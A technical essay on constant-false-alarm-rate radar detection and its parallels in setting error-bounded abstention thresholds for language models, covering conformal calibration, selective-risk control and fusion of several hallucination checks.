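A lower false alarm rate increases the loss because that rate depends on rarer noise peaks. With 16 cells and a rate of one in a million, the loss is 2.0 dB.

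Weinberg (2018), in *A Note on the Bayesian Approach to Sliding Window Detector Development*, cites a 1994 proof by Gandhi and Kassam that, for exponential noise and fluctuating targets, no sliding-window detector with a constant false alarm rate outperforms cell averaging. The paper also derives the cell-averaging detector by assuming no prior knowledge of the noise power and predicting the cell under test from its neighbours.

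### What the noise has to be like

The derivation makes three assumptions about the noise:

- An empty cell under test has the same noise distribution as the reference cells.
- All these cells are independent of one another.
- The engineer knows the shape of the distribution, here exponential, and only its scale is unknown.

The noise can be a thousand times stronger at one distance than at another, as long as it hardly changes within each window. Windows can be very short. TU Berlin's car radar has range gates of about 15 centimetres, so a window of 16 reference cells, four guard cells and the cell under test covers about three metres.

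The detector also needs no labelled examples of noise. It treats every reference cell as empty, which works because targets are rare. A longer window gives a better estimate but is more likely to contain a target or a change in the clutter, so the table above does not show that the longest possible window is best.

### Clutter edges

At the edge of a rain shower or a coastline, some reference cells lie in strong clutter and others in weak noise. The false alarm rate is then the product, over all reference cells, of 1/(1 + (a/N)r), where r is the reference cell's average power divided by that of the cell under test.

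Suppose the cell under test lies just inside a region of clutter ten times stronger than the noise outside, with eight of its 16 reference cells on each side of the edge. The quiet cells lower the noise estimate, so the false alarm rate rises from 0.01% to 0.55%. With even stronger clutter, it approaches 1%. A fixed threshold set for the quiet side would do far worse, raising a false alarm in 40% of the cells in the tenfold clutter.

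Just outside the edge, the estimate is too high instead. The radar raises hardly any false alarms, but it detects a fluctuating target 100 times stronger than the noise only 52% of the time, down from the normal 88%.

Weinberg simulated the edge of a region of clutter passing over a window of 32 reference cells, following a 1988 analysis by Gandhi and Kassam. As clutter filled the first half of the window, the false alarm rate fell below its intended value of 1 in 10,000. The rate jumped above that value when the clutter reached the cell under test, then returned to the intended value as clutter filled the rest of the window.

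Greatest-of CFAR averages the two halves of the window separately and uses the larger average. Just inside an edge, the larger average nearly always comes from the half in the clutter, so the threshold stays high. In the example above, the false alarm rate rises to 0.10% instead of 0.55%. It still rises because the threshold is now based on eight clutter cells, while the multiplier is set for choosing between two halves with the same noise. The loss in uniform noise is small, less than 0.3 dB according to *Radar CFAR Thresholding in Clutter and Multiple Target Situations* (Rohling, 1983). The method does not help with a patch of clutter much narrower than the window, because both halves then contain quiet cells.

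### Other targets in the window

A second target among the reference cells raises the noise estimate and can hide the target in the cell under test, an effect called target masking. For a false alarm rate of one in a million with 16 reference cells, Rohling gives a greatest-of multiplier of 19.36. A strong target adds at least an eighth of its power to the average of its half, so it raises the threshold by about 2.4 times that power. If two steady targets of equal strength lie in each other's reference cells, the radar detects neither, no matter how strong they are.

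Smallest-of CFAR uses the smaller of the two averages, which keeps a target in one half of the window from raising the threshold, but not targets in both halves. At clutter edges, the smaller average is the worst choice. Vrckovnik and Faubert compared the methods in a simulated airborne radar with a clutter peak of 60 dB, a million times the noise power. Smallest-of performed much worse than cell averaging and greatest-of, though all three lost a lot of sensitivity. Larger windows helped, but they concluded that this kind of clutter needed more sophisticated methods.

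Rohling proposed ordered-statistic CFAR, which sorts the reference cells by power and uses a single value from the sorted list as the noise estimate, typically the one three-quarters of the way up. With 16 cells, the estimate is the 12th-smallest power, so it still comes from a noise cell when up to four cells contain strong targets. The targets do raise the estimate, because the 12th-smallest power then ranks higher among the remaining noise cells. One strong target raises it by 14% on average, and four raise it by a factor of 2.4. With cell averaging, a single target 100 times stronger than the noise would raise the estimate sevenfold.

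The table compares the four methods, using the formulas for exponential noise with 16 reference cells and an intended false alarm rate of 0.01%. The target and its neighbour both fluctuate and are on average 100 times stronger than the noise. The last column is for a cell just inside clutter ten times stronger than the noise outside.

| Noise estimate | CFAR loss | Target detected when alone | Detected with an equal neighbour | False alarm rate at the edge |
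|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all cells | 1.3 dB | 88% | 50% | 0.55% |
| Greatest-of | 1.5 dB | 88% | 39% | 0.10% |
| Smallest-of | 2.3 dB | 86% | 83% | 17% |
| Ordered-statistic (12th of 16) | 1.9 dB | 87% | 85% | 1.2% |

The ordered-statistic detector's result at the clutter edge is worse than its reputation suggests. Rohling describes its response to clutter areas as almost ideal, Purdue University rates it good at edges, and TU Berlin rates it moderate. But when half of the reference cells are quiet, the 12th-smallest value is usually only the fourth-smallest of the eight clutter values, so the estimate is about half what the multiplier assumes. Rohling's plots show only a few short clutter areas, so even a false alarm rate of 1% in the edge cells could easily go unnoticed. *Heterogeneous performance evaluation of sophisticated versions of CFAR detection schemes* warns that a detector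 that handles several targets well may still produce excessive false alarms at clutter edges.

A longer window also does less harm with Rohling's method. In uniform noise, at a false alarm rate of one in a million, the method needs an echo 0.93 dB stronger than cell averaging does with the same 16 cells. With 32 cells, it can detect an echo 0.56 dB weaker than cell averaging can with 16. This makes it the best of the four methods for a radar that often has to detect several targets close together, provided the operator can tolerate some false alarms along clutter edges.

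### Sea clutter and heavy tails

None of these methods helps if the noise doesn't follow the assumed distribution. Early radars had large cells, each containing many waves, and the power of their combined echo was nearly exponentially distributed. Modern radars have much smaller cells, in which single waves produce strong spikes. *Maritime surveillance radar detection performance prediction in sea clutter* models the echo as rapid fluctuation around a local average that varies from place to place.

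Suppose the local average is 0.5 in nine-tenths of the cells and 5.5 in the rest, scattered at random. The overall average is 1, and a radar with a very long window would estimate it correctly. A threshold of 9.21, intended to give 1 false alarm in 10,000, would actually give about 190, almost all from the cells with the higher local average. Every cell has the same distribution here, so the failure is entirely due to the shape of that distribution.

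One remedy is to match the detector to the clutter. If the power follows a log-normal or Weibull distribution, two common models with heavy tails, its logarithm has a fixed shape but an unknown centre and spread. The log-t detector takes the logarithm of the power in the cell under test, subtracts the average logarithm of the reference cells and divides by their standard deviation. This removes both unknowns, so one threshold works for every distribution in the same family. Other distributions are harder to handle. Weinberg reports that the classical designs do not keep the rate constant for the K-distribution, a standard model of high-resolution sea clutter, and lose a lot of sensitivity. Pareto distributions are easier, and detectors with a fully constant rate exist for one of their two main types.

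Another remedy is to use only the cells' ranks by power. If the cell under test is empty and all cells have the same continuous distribution, it is equally likely to hold any rank, whatever the distribution's shape. With 16 reference cells, it will have the highest power by chance once in 17 times. This is the lowest nonzero false alarm rate such a test can achieve from one measurement, and reaching 1 in 10,000 would take 9,999 reference cells. Rank-based radars therefore combine several pulses. Requiring the highest rank on four independent pulses in a row lowers the rate to about 1 in 84,000. Despite its name, ordered-statistic CFAR is not a rank test, because its multiplier depends on the shape of the noise distribution.

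A detector can also work without assuming equal power within the window. Coluccia, Orlando and Ricci (2021), in *Adaptive Radar Detection in Heterogeneous Clutter-dominated Environments*, take several samples from each cell and estimate a separate power level for every reference cell. They prove that, with a suitable starting estimate, the false alarm rate does not depend on those levels. The cells must still share a pattern of correlation between samples, and the noise in each must be Gaussian.

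### What a constant average can hide

Ghatak (2025), in *Distribution Bounds on the Conditional ROC in a Poisson Field of Interferers*, argues that engineers should look at how the false alarm rate varies between scenes as well as its average. In the paper's example, an average rate of 10% across a network could mean that every radar has a rate of 10%, or that one radar in ten always raises an alarm and the others never do.

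Ghatak simulated radars surrounded by randomly placed sources of interference and calculated a false alarm rate for each layout. At one threshold the average rate was 17%, but more than 60% of the radars had a higher rate. At another setting the average was 29%, with rates of about 0.5% for the best fifth of the radars and above 60% for the worst fifth. Ghatak concludes that engineers should design for a percentile, such as the rate that 90% of radars stay below.

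Ghatak's radars all use one fixed threshold, so these figures do not show that a CFAR detector's rate would vary as much. But the argument applies to CFAR too. If 1% of a scene's cells lie just inside clutter edges like the one above, cell averaging has an average false alarm rate of 0.015%, close to the intended 0.01%, but over a third of the false alarms come from that 1% of cells. *Analysis of high-resolution land clutter*, which reports measurements from a fixed radar at Malvern in England, similarly found that small areas with unusual echoes caused most of the false alarms in the scene.

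Even in uniform noise, the constant rate is an average over the random powers in the reference cells. With 16 cells and an intended rate of 1 in 10,000, the median window has a rate of about 1 in 200,000. About one window in seven has a noise estimate low enough to push its rate above 1 in 10,000, and these windows raise the average. To keep 95% of windows at or below 1 in 10,000, an engineer has to raise the multiplier from 12.45 to about 14.7, and the radar then needs another 0.8 dB of echo power to detect the same share of targets.

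## Setting an abstention threshold with a guaranteed error rate

CFAR detection keeps a radar's false alarm rate constant even when the noise level is unknown. The closest counterpart for a language model is conformal calibration, which limits the false alarm rate without assuming a particular score distribution. It compares each new score with the scores of answers already graded as right, and the model abstains if too few of those scores are at least as high as the new one.

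### The conformal p-value

Let s be the score of a new answer, and take n calibration answers that are known to be right. The conformal p-value is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s) / (n + 1).

The system abstains when p ≤ α, where α is the highest acceptable false alarm rate.

The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that reordering the new answer and the calibration answers would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from the same pool of questions satisfy this assumption. If the new answer is right, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores. If it ranks r-th from the top, r − 1 calibration scores lie above it, so p = r/(n + 1). At most α(n + 1) of the n + 1 ranks give p ≤ α, so the probability of a false alarm is at most α. Ties can only raise p, so the bound still holds.

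The exchangeability assumption is about right answers, but an operator samples questions. In *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove that if the questions are exchangeable, the score of a new right answer is exchangeable with the scores of the right answers in the calibration set.

Suppose there are 999 right answers in the calibration set and α = 0.05. If 20 calibration scores are at least as high as the new one, p is 21/1,000 = 0.021 and the system abstains. If 80 are, p is 0.081 and it answers. Because p is at most 0.05 exactly when the new score exceeds the 50th-highest calibration score, the system can use that score as its threshold instead of computing p every time.

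### The rate with a single calibration set

The 5% bound is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, but in practice there is only one, as Reehorst and Schniter (2025) point out in *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*, a paper on recognising unusual images. The true false alarm rate varies between calibration sets, following a beta distribution, here with parameters 50 and 950, a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 0.69 percentage points. About 95% of calibration sets give a rate between 3.7% and 6.4%, and nearly half give more than 5%.

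Reehorst and Schniter therefore choose a stricter rank, so that the false alarm rate stays within α with a stated probability. With 999 answers, raising the threshold to the 39th-highest score keeps the rate at or below 5% for at least 95% of calibration sets. The average rate falls to 3.9%. Radar engineers make the same kind of correction when they raise the CFAR multiplier to keep the false alarm rate within its limit in 95% of windows.

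With n right answers in the calibration set, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 needs at least 9,999 right answers. With exactly 9,999, the threshold is the highest of their scores, and the true false alarm rate would exceed the target for about 37% of calibration sets. Keeping the rate within the target for 95% of sets takes 29,956 right answers, far more than most benchmarks contain.

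### Comparison with CFAR

Calibration answers serve the same purpose as the reference cells, but they are harder to obtain because someone has to grade them. A radar measures its reference cells again for every decision, while the operator collects the calibration answers once and uses them for every later question.

Cell averaging holds its false-alarm rate at any noise power, but only if the noise is exponential. A conformal p-value depends only on ranks, so it works for any distribution, as a radar's rank test does. But it needs a large sample, because ranks can't be used to extrapolate beyond the observed data. Cell averaging can reach a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 with 16 cells because it extrapolates the tail of a known distribution.

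A small calibration set also lowers the detection rate, much as a short window causes a CFAR loss. In the earlier example with two normal distributions 1.5 standard deviations apart, a system that knew the score distribution exactly would detect 44.2% of errors at a false alarm rate of 5%. With 999 calibration answers, the average is 44.1%, or about 40% with the stricter threshold at the 39th-highest score. With 19 answers, the fewest that allow a false alarm rate of 5%, the average is 38%.

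Wrong answers that a grader has marked right have an effect similar to target masking. They tend to have high scores, so they raise the threshold and let other wrong answers through. If 5% of the calibration answers in the example are actually wrong, the false alarm rate falls to 3.3% and the detection rate drops from 44% to 37%. The damage is limited because one bad label moves the threshold by at most one rank, however extreme its score, whereas with cell averaging a stronger stray target always does more harm.

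Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) prove a similar limit in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*. If hallucinations distort the calibration distribution by at most γ at any point, the estimate is off by at most γ plus the sampling error. They conclude that calibration doesn't need labels when hallucinations are rare, just as a radar doesn't need them because targets are rare. But language models often get many answers wrong. If 30% of the answers in the example were wrong and nobody removed them, the detection rate would fall to 15%.

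The opposite grading mistake, marking right answers wrong, can break the guarantee, and Cacioli's automatic grader often made it. If those answers have unusually high scores, leaving them out makes the threshold too low, and the false alarm rate exceeds α.

### Three different guarantees

Calibrating on right answers limits false alarms. To limit misses, an operator calibrates on wrong answers instead and ranks from the other end. With m wrong answers, the system answers only if

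(1 + number of calibration scores ≤ s) / (m + 1)

is at most the permitted miss rate. The proof is the same with the roles exchanged. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, calibrate on hallucinated answers for this reason.

Limiting selective risk requires examples of both right and wrong answers, because the risk depends on how many of each the system gives. Statisticians call this controlling the false discovery rate, which here is the expected share of wrong answers among those given.

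The table sets each limit at 10% for the two normal distributions and ignores sampling error. The first four results assume an error prevalence of 30%. The last column keeps the same thresholds and raises the prevalence to 60%.

| Limit of 10% on | False alarm rate | Miss rate | Coverage | Selective risk | Selective risk at 60% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 10% | 41% | 75% | 16.5% | 41% |
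| Misses | 41% | 10% | 44% | 6.8% | 20% |
| Selective risk | 27% | 19% | 57% | 10% | 28% |

Users usually want the limit on selective risk, since they see only the answers given and need to know how far to trust them. Xu and colleagues make the same point against an earlier method, which limits the share of all questions that get a wrong answer. A system can meet that limit by answering few questions. A limit on misses suits an operator who must catch most errors, however many there are, for instance before a human review.

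Selective risk is also the only one of the three that depends on the prevalence of errors, so its limit fails when errors become more common (last column).

### Limiting selective risk with COIN

Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *COIN*, choose the threshold from an upper confidence bound on selective risk. The operator sets a target α and a failure probability δ, such as 10% and 5%. The procedure then has four steps:

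1. The model answers every calibration question, and a grader marks the answers.
2. For a candidate threshold, the program counts the answers with lower scores (m) and the wrong ones among them (w).
3. It finds the highest true error rate at which w or fewer errors in m answers would still have a probability of at least δ. This is the Clopper-Pearson bound.
4. It raises the threshold as long as the bound stays at or below α, and keeps the last value that passes.

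With α = 10% and δ = 5%, a threshold that gives 200 calibration answers passes if at most 12 of them (6%) are wrong. The gap between 6% and 10% allows for the possibility that the calibration set has unusually few errors by chance. A threshold that gives fewer than 29 answers fails even if all of them are correct, so the search has to start at a threshold that gives enough answers.

Stopping at the first failure limits the chance of choosing too high a threshold. If the candidate thresholds are fixed in advance, the search can make this error only by passing the first threshold whose true risk exceeds α, and the bound there is wrong at most 5% of the time. Testing every threshold and keeping the highest one that passes creates many chances for a threshold to pass by luck. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) therefore divides δ by the number of thresholds, and describes a search without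 this correction as uncertified.

Wang and colleagues tested COIN on five language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions) and TriviaQA. Over 100 random splits of the data, the average selective risk stayed below the target. They also compared COIN with conformal alignment, an earlier method that computes a p-value for every new answer. With Qwen2.5-14B on CommonsenseQA and a target of 15%, COIN kept 85% of the model's correct answers, 36 percentage points more than conformal alignment. With a 19% target, it kept all of them. On TriviaQA, COIN's advantage reached 40 points.

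These percentages count a trial as zero if its selective risk on the test questions exceeded the target. This explains why a version of COIN with the looser Hoeffding bound scored 92% for Vicuna-13B at a target of 25%, 13 points more than the Clopper-Pearson version. A looser bound never allows a higher threshold, so it cannot have produced more right answers in any trial. The Hoeffding version must have scored higher because its risk exceeded the target in fewer trials. The scoring rule could also explain part of COIN's lead over conformal alignment, but it seems more likely to have reduced that lead, because COIN's risk was close to the target.

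Smaller calibration sets made COIN more conservative. With a target of 15%, Qwen2.5-14B had a selective risk of 12.6% when half of the TriviaQA questions were used for calibration and 10.2% when a tenth were. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) measured how calibration set size affected coverage for a similar rule with a target of 10%, in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*. With 25 graded science questions for calibration, Llama 3.1 8B could not answer anything. It answered 28% of questions with 50, 56% with 100 and 70% with 500.

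### Less cautious rules

Because COIN leaves a margin for chance, it withholds answers that would often have been acceptable. LEC, a later method by some of the same researchers, drops most of this margin and is designed to meet the target error rate only on average over calibration sets. It accepts a threshold if w + 1 ≤ αm, where w is the number of errors among the m answers given and α is the target. With 200 answers given and a target of 10%, LEC allows 19 errors and COIN allows 12.

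Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, found that LEC does not always keep even the average selective risk within the target. They constructed a distribution for which, with 25 calibration answers and a target of 20%, the exact selective risk is 20.8%. This happens because w − αm can fall again after it has risen, since each additional right answer lowers it. A search for the highest passing threshold can therefore select one that passes only because of a chance dip.

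The repaired method first certifies a cautious threshold on separate graded data. It can then use the calibration set to raise that threshold by a limited number of ranks. The table shows the more permissive version of this method with Qwen2.5-32B at a target of 20%.

| | LEC, coverage | LEC, selective risk | Repaired, coverage | Repaired, selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 99.96% | 16.0% | 77.5% | 7.8% |
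| TriviaQA | 63.8% | 20.2% | 39.0% | 10.4% |

Giving up a quarter of all answers to prevent an excess of less than one percentage point is not worthwhile, although the excess might be larger for other distributions. High-probability tests like those COIN builds on look like the better choice, because they allowed more answers than the repaired method in 51 of 60 settings and their guarantee applies to the particular calibration set the operator has.

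Xu and colleagues instead start by fixing coverage, the share of questions to answer. They then bound the share of right answers that this retains, and combine the two by Bayes' rule into a lower limit on the accuracy of the answers given. The formula treats the accuracy measured on the calibration set as exact, so the limit is less certain than it looks. With their best score, the answers given were 75% accurate on average over six datasets.

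All these rules count every wrong answer equally. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) extends the guarantee to errors of varying severity, which the operator can measure with any bounded score.

### Thresholds for groups of questions

A calibration set that mixes all kinds of question gives a single threshold, like a radar that averages the noise over the whole sky. Suppose that a fifth of a system's right answers concern tax law and the rest geography. The false alarm rate could then be 5% overall but 1% for geography and 21% for tax law. A CFAR radar avoids this problem by estimating the noise from neighbouring cells only. Doing the same here requires deciding which questions count as neighbours.

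No finite sample can give a useful guarantee for each possible question separately without further assumptions, as *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) notes. The simplest alternative is to divide the questions into groups and calibrate each group separately, which statisticians call Mondrian calibration. The earlier proof then applies within each group if the new question is exchangeable with the calibration questions in its group.

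Salem and colleagues tested group thresholds on 1,172 science questions from ARC-Challenge. They divided the questions into easy, medium and hard, calibrated on equal numbers of each, and tested on a mix in which half the questions were hard. The target was a selective risk of 10% with 95% confidence. The table gives the share of 500 trials in which the measured risk exceeded 10%. The researchers first grouped the questions by the model's own score. A threshold on that score might then fail by construction, so they repeated the test with groups based on another model's score.

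| Model | One threshold, own groups | Group thresholds, own groups | One threshold, other model's groups | Group thresholds, other model's groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 47% | 0% | 31% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 0% | 36% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 15% | 11% | 39% | 7% |

Group thresholds clearly helped, but the comparison overstates their benefit. Qwen's average selective risk with its own groups was 9.9% with one threshold and 3.4% with three. Because 3.4% is far below the target, the group thresholds were much stricter than necessary, and a single stricter threshold might have prevented many of the same failures.

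The single threshold was also too lax when the mix of questions stayed the same, with an error rate above the target in 9% to 11% of trials. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set, but the Clopper-Pearson bound holds at any sample size. A more likely cause is that their rule tests 100 thresholds and keeps the highest one that passes, without correcting for the number of tests. Chance variation in the test questions would also add to the failures. When they tightened only the confidence level for Qwen, the share of failed trials fell from 11.0% to 5.4%.

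Their full method also makes the guarantee hold for all groups at once by dividing the 5% failure probability among them. If a question fails its group's threshold, the system tries the threshold of a broader group. In the original mix, this eliminated the failures for Qwen and Llama but reduced Qwen's coverage from 85% to 48%. An operator who needs the same reliability for every group may accept that loss of coverage, but it is too large for one who cares only about the average.

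The main practical limit is small groups, because each group needs its own 19 right answers for a false alarm rate of 5%, or 29 error-free answers for a selective risk of 10%. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) describes moving a small group's threshold towards the overall one. This makes the threshold more stable, but the exact guarantee for the group no longer applies.

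### Inferred groups and nearest neighbours

Questions often have no group labels. Wang, Bakman and colleagues train a classifier to estimate the probability that a new question belongs to each group, and weight the calibration data accordingly. Suppose a question is 80% likely to be about geography and 20% likely to be about tax law. If 2% of correct geography answers and 20% of correct tax answers have scores at least as high as the new one, the weighted share is 5.6%, so a system with α = 0.05 would answer. In one version of the method, the guarantee only requires the classifier's estimates to be right on average over the questions in use.

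A test of this method used photographs from 26 subpopulations in 100 random mixes. The program had to produce lists of possible labels that included the right one 95% of the time. A single threshold fell short of 95% in some mixes, while the weighted thresholds met the target in all of them. Using the hardest subpopulation's threshold everywhere also met the target, but it produced much longer lists than necessary.

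The nearest-neighbour method needs no group labels. It converts each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then selects the calibration questions closest to the new one, gives the most similar ones the most weight, and sets a threshold for that question alone. Wang, Bakman and colleagues applied it to Llama 3 8B with 1,638 calibration questions, half from TriviaQA and half from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They aimed to detect a fixed share of hallucinations as the mix of the two datasets varied. Both a single threshold and the local thresholds came close to the target on average, but the detection rate varied less from mix to mix with the local thresholds.

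This was an easy test, because any embedding can separate trivia questions from mathematics problems. It shows that the method can recover two obvious groups, but not that similar questions within a group have similar scores.

Neighbouring radar cells have similar noise because the same rain or the same stretch of sea fills them. No comparable physical cause makes a model equally reliable on neighbouring questions in an embedding. Two questions about the capitals of island states lie close together, but the model may have read one answer thousands of times and the other hardly ever. Similarity of meaning is a poor guide to this difference. The model's reliability could change abruptly between any two neighbours, and the embedding would not show where.

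An operator can check a proposed grouping by applying one threshold to every group and comparing their false alarm rates on fresh graded questions. With 200 right answers in a group, the 95% margin around a rate of 5% is about 3 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect the gap between geography and tax law in the example above, but not a difference between 4% and 6%.

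## Combining several independent checks

A system can use several checks, rather than one score, to decide whether to abstain. It can search for documents that support the answer, ask a second model whether the answer is right, and sample the first model again to see whether it gives the same answer. Each check produces its own false alarms and misses, so the system needs a rule for combining the results into one decision.

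Radar engineers call this problem distributed detection. Several sensors, often far apart, each apply a threshold to their own measurements and report only yes or no to a fusion centre, which makes the final decision. Reporting one bit takes far less communication capacity than sending the raw measurements. Tenney and Sandell analysed such networks in 1981 but did not design the fusion rule. Chair and Varshney supplied that rule in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* (1986).

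### The Chair-Varshney rule

Suppose several checks examine one answer, and check i has detection rate Dᵢ and false alarm rate Fᵢ. The fusion centre receives a pattern of alarms and silences. As with a single score, the best decision is to abstain when the pattern's likelihood ratio is at least k. This is the constant in the Bayes rule, and it depends on the error prevalence and the costs.

The rule assumes that the checks are conditionally independent. Among wrong answers, one check's verdict then gives no information about another's, and the same holds among right answers. (Over all answers together, good checks still agree more often than chance, because errors tend to set off all of them.) The probability of a pattern is then the product of the probabilities of the single verdicts. An alarm from check i multiplies the likelihood ratio by Dᵢ/Fᵢ, and silence multiplies it by (1 − Dᵢ)/(1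 − Fᵢ). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the system abstains when

Σ ln(Dᵢ/Fᵢ) over the alarms + Σ ln((1 − Dᵢ)/(1 − Fᵢ)) over the silent checks ≥ ln k.

If a check's detection rate is higher than its false alarm rate, an alarm adds a positive number and silence adds a negative one. Silence is therefore evidence that the answer is right, and it is stronger evidence when the check rarely misses an error. If the two rates are equal, the check adds zero either way. A check that failed to run, for example because the search engine was down, should also add zero instead of counting as silent.

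Chair and Varshney take each detector's threshold as fixed. Choosing the thresholds together with the fusion rule is much harder. In *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors*, Viswanathan and Varshney (1997) count 7,581 possible fusion rules for five sensors, even after excluding rules in which an extra alarm could cancel a detection. Each rule has its own best set of thresholds, and identical sensors sometimes do better with different thresholds.

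### Three checks on one answer

The next table gives invented rates for three checks and the amount each verdict adds to the sum.

| Check | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Alarm adds | Silence adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 0.8 | 0.1 | +2.08 | −1.50 |
| Second model | 0.7 | 0.2 | +1.25 | −0.98 |
| Consistency | 0.6 | 0.3 | +0.69 | −0.56 |

Three checks can produce eight patterns. The last column below assumes an error prevalence of 30%.

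| Checks that raise an alarm | Sum | Chance that the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 4.03 | 96% |
| Retrieval and second model | 2.77 | 87% |
| Retrieval and consistency | 1.79 | 72% |
| Retrieval only | 0.54 | 42% |
| Second model and consistency | 0.44 | 40% |
| Second model only | −0.81 | 16% |
| Consistency only | −1.79 | 7% |
| None | −3.04 | 2% |

When only the retrieval check raises an alarm, the sum is 0.54. When only the other two raise alarms, it is 0.44. The retrieval check therefore carries about as much weight as the other two together. A majority vote counts all three equally, so it gives the answer in the first case and withholds it in the second, although the answer is slightly more likely to be wrong in the first.

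If a wrong answer loses 3 points, ln k is −0.25, so the system should abstain when the retrieval check raises an alarm or both other checks do. The next table compares this rule with the alternatives.

| Rule | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Selective risk | Points per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval check alone | 80% | 10% | 8.7% | 0.45 |
| Majority vote | 79% | 10% | 9.2% | 0.44 |
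| Chair-Varshney | 88% | 15% | 5.6% | 0.49 |

The majority vote does slightly worse than its best member alone, so adding the other two checks in a majority vote doesn't help. The best rule also depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If the penalty is 1 point, ln k is 0.85, and the system should abstain only when the retrieval check and at least one other check raise alarms. If the penalty is 9 points, ln k is −1.35, and the system should abstain on an alarm from the second model alone, but not on one from the consistency check alone.

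### Counting alarms

If all the checks have the same rates, every alarm adds the same amount and only the number of alarms matters. The rule then becomes "abstain if at least k of the n checks raise an alarm", known as k-of-n voting. (This k is a number of alarms, unlike the constant in the Bayes rule.) For three independent checks that each have a detection rate of 0.8 and a false alarm rate of 0.1, the binomial formula gives these results:

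| Alarms required | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 0.992 | 0.271 |
| Two of three | 0.896 | 0.028 |
| Three of three | 0.512 | 0.001 |

Compared with a single check, requiring alarms from at least two of three checks raises the detection rate from 0.8 to 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³ = 0.896 and lowers the false alarm rate from 0.1 to 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. At a prevalence of 30%, the best threshold is two alarms if a wrong answer loses 1 or 3 points, and one alarm if it loses 9.

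Two identical checks do not offer this gain. Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias (1987), in *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems*, prove that improving on a single detector at the same false alarm rate requires at least three detectors. With two, requiring both alarms gives a detection rate of 0.64 and a false alarm rate of 0.01, while requiring either gives 0.96 and 0.19. To return to a false alarm rate of 0.1, the system has to toss a coin whenever the checks disagree, which brings the detection rate back to exactly 0.8. With three checks and a similar random choice, the detection rate would be 0.92 at the same false alarm rate.

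Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks*, note that counting votes matches the Chair-Varshney rule only when all detectors have the same error rates. Work on language models nonetheless often weights votes equally. *Count Evidence, Not Sentences* (2026) observes that researchers still rely largely on equal votes when they use these models to measure the views expressed in long texts.

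*Ensembling LLMs for AI-Augmented Cybersecurity Software Requirements Generation* (Perez-Acuna, Martín and Yelmo, 2026) compared equal and weighted votes. In 24 runs, four language models proposed security requirements for a computer system, and experts judged 72 of the proposals valid and 111 hallucinated. Each run counted as a vote for every requirement it proposed. The best single configuration had an AUROC of 0.70, equal votes reached 0.82, and weights based on each model family's reliability reached 0.87. Most of the gain therefore came from combining the runs rather than from weighting them. The runs covered only ten items of one security standard, so the gain from weighting could easily be larger or smaller elsewhere.

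Checks sometimes return their own answer instead of a yes or no. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) shows that the answer from a model with accuracy a should then get weight ln(a × m/(1 − a)), where m is the number of other possible answers. With two possible answers, a model with 80% accuracy has a weight of 1.39 and outvotes two models with 60% accuracy that agree on the other answer, whose weights total 0.81. With four possible answers, the two weaker models win by 3.01 to 2.48, because independent errors would rarely produce the same wrong answer.

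### Turning several scores into one test

A yes-or-no decision discards how far the score was from the threshold. Thomopoulos and colleagues calculated the loss for four sensors with normally distributed measurements, each with a detection rate of 0.95 and a false alarm rate of 0.05. Requiring at least two alarms gives a detection rate of 0.9995 and a false alarm rate of 0.014. Adding up the raw measurements instead can give a detection rate of 0.9998 with a false alarm rate of only 0.001. Radars that are far apart may have to accept such a loss, but a program that runs all its checks on the same computer can keep the scores.

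If the score densities were known and the scores were independent, the program could add up the scores' log-likelihood ratios, as the Chair-Varshney rule adds a term for each verdict. But the densities are rarely known, and scores computed from the same repeated samples are far from independent. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli's method (*Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, 2026) requires neither condition. It converts each score into a conformal p-value, its rank among the scores of right answers, and combines the p-values with limits that hold for any dependence between them.

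Simply abstaining when any p-value is at most 10% would raise too many false alarms. With three independent scores the rate would be 27%. Li and colleagues instead sort the K p-values from smallest to largest and raise an alarm if, for some j, the j-th smallest is at most

c × j, where c = α / (K × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)).

(This leaves out one correction, explained below.) With three scores and α = 10%, c is 0.018. The system abstains if at least one p-value is at most 0.018, at least two are at most 0.036, or all three are at most 0.055. P-values of 0.04, 0.05 and 0.05 therefore make it abstain together, although none of them would do so alone.

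The probability of an alarm on a right answer is at most α even if the p-values depend on each other. In the proof, a p-value has weight 1 if it is at most c, 1/2 if it lies between c and 2c, 1/3 between 2c and 3c, and so on up to 1/K, with no weight above Kc. An alarm means that, for some j, at least j p-values are at most cj. Each of them weighs at least 1/j, so the total weight is at least 1. The probability of an alarm therefore cannot exceed the expected total weight. For a right answer, each p-value falls in any one of these intervals with probability at most about c, so its expected weight is at most c × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K). These bounds add up to α over the K p-values, and expected values can be added whether or not the p-values are independent.

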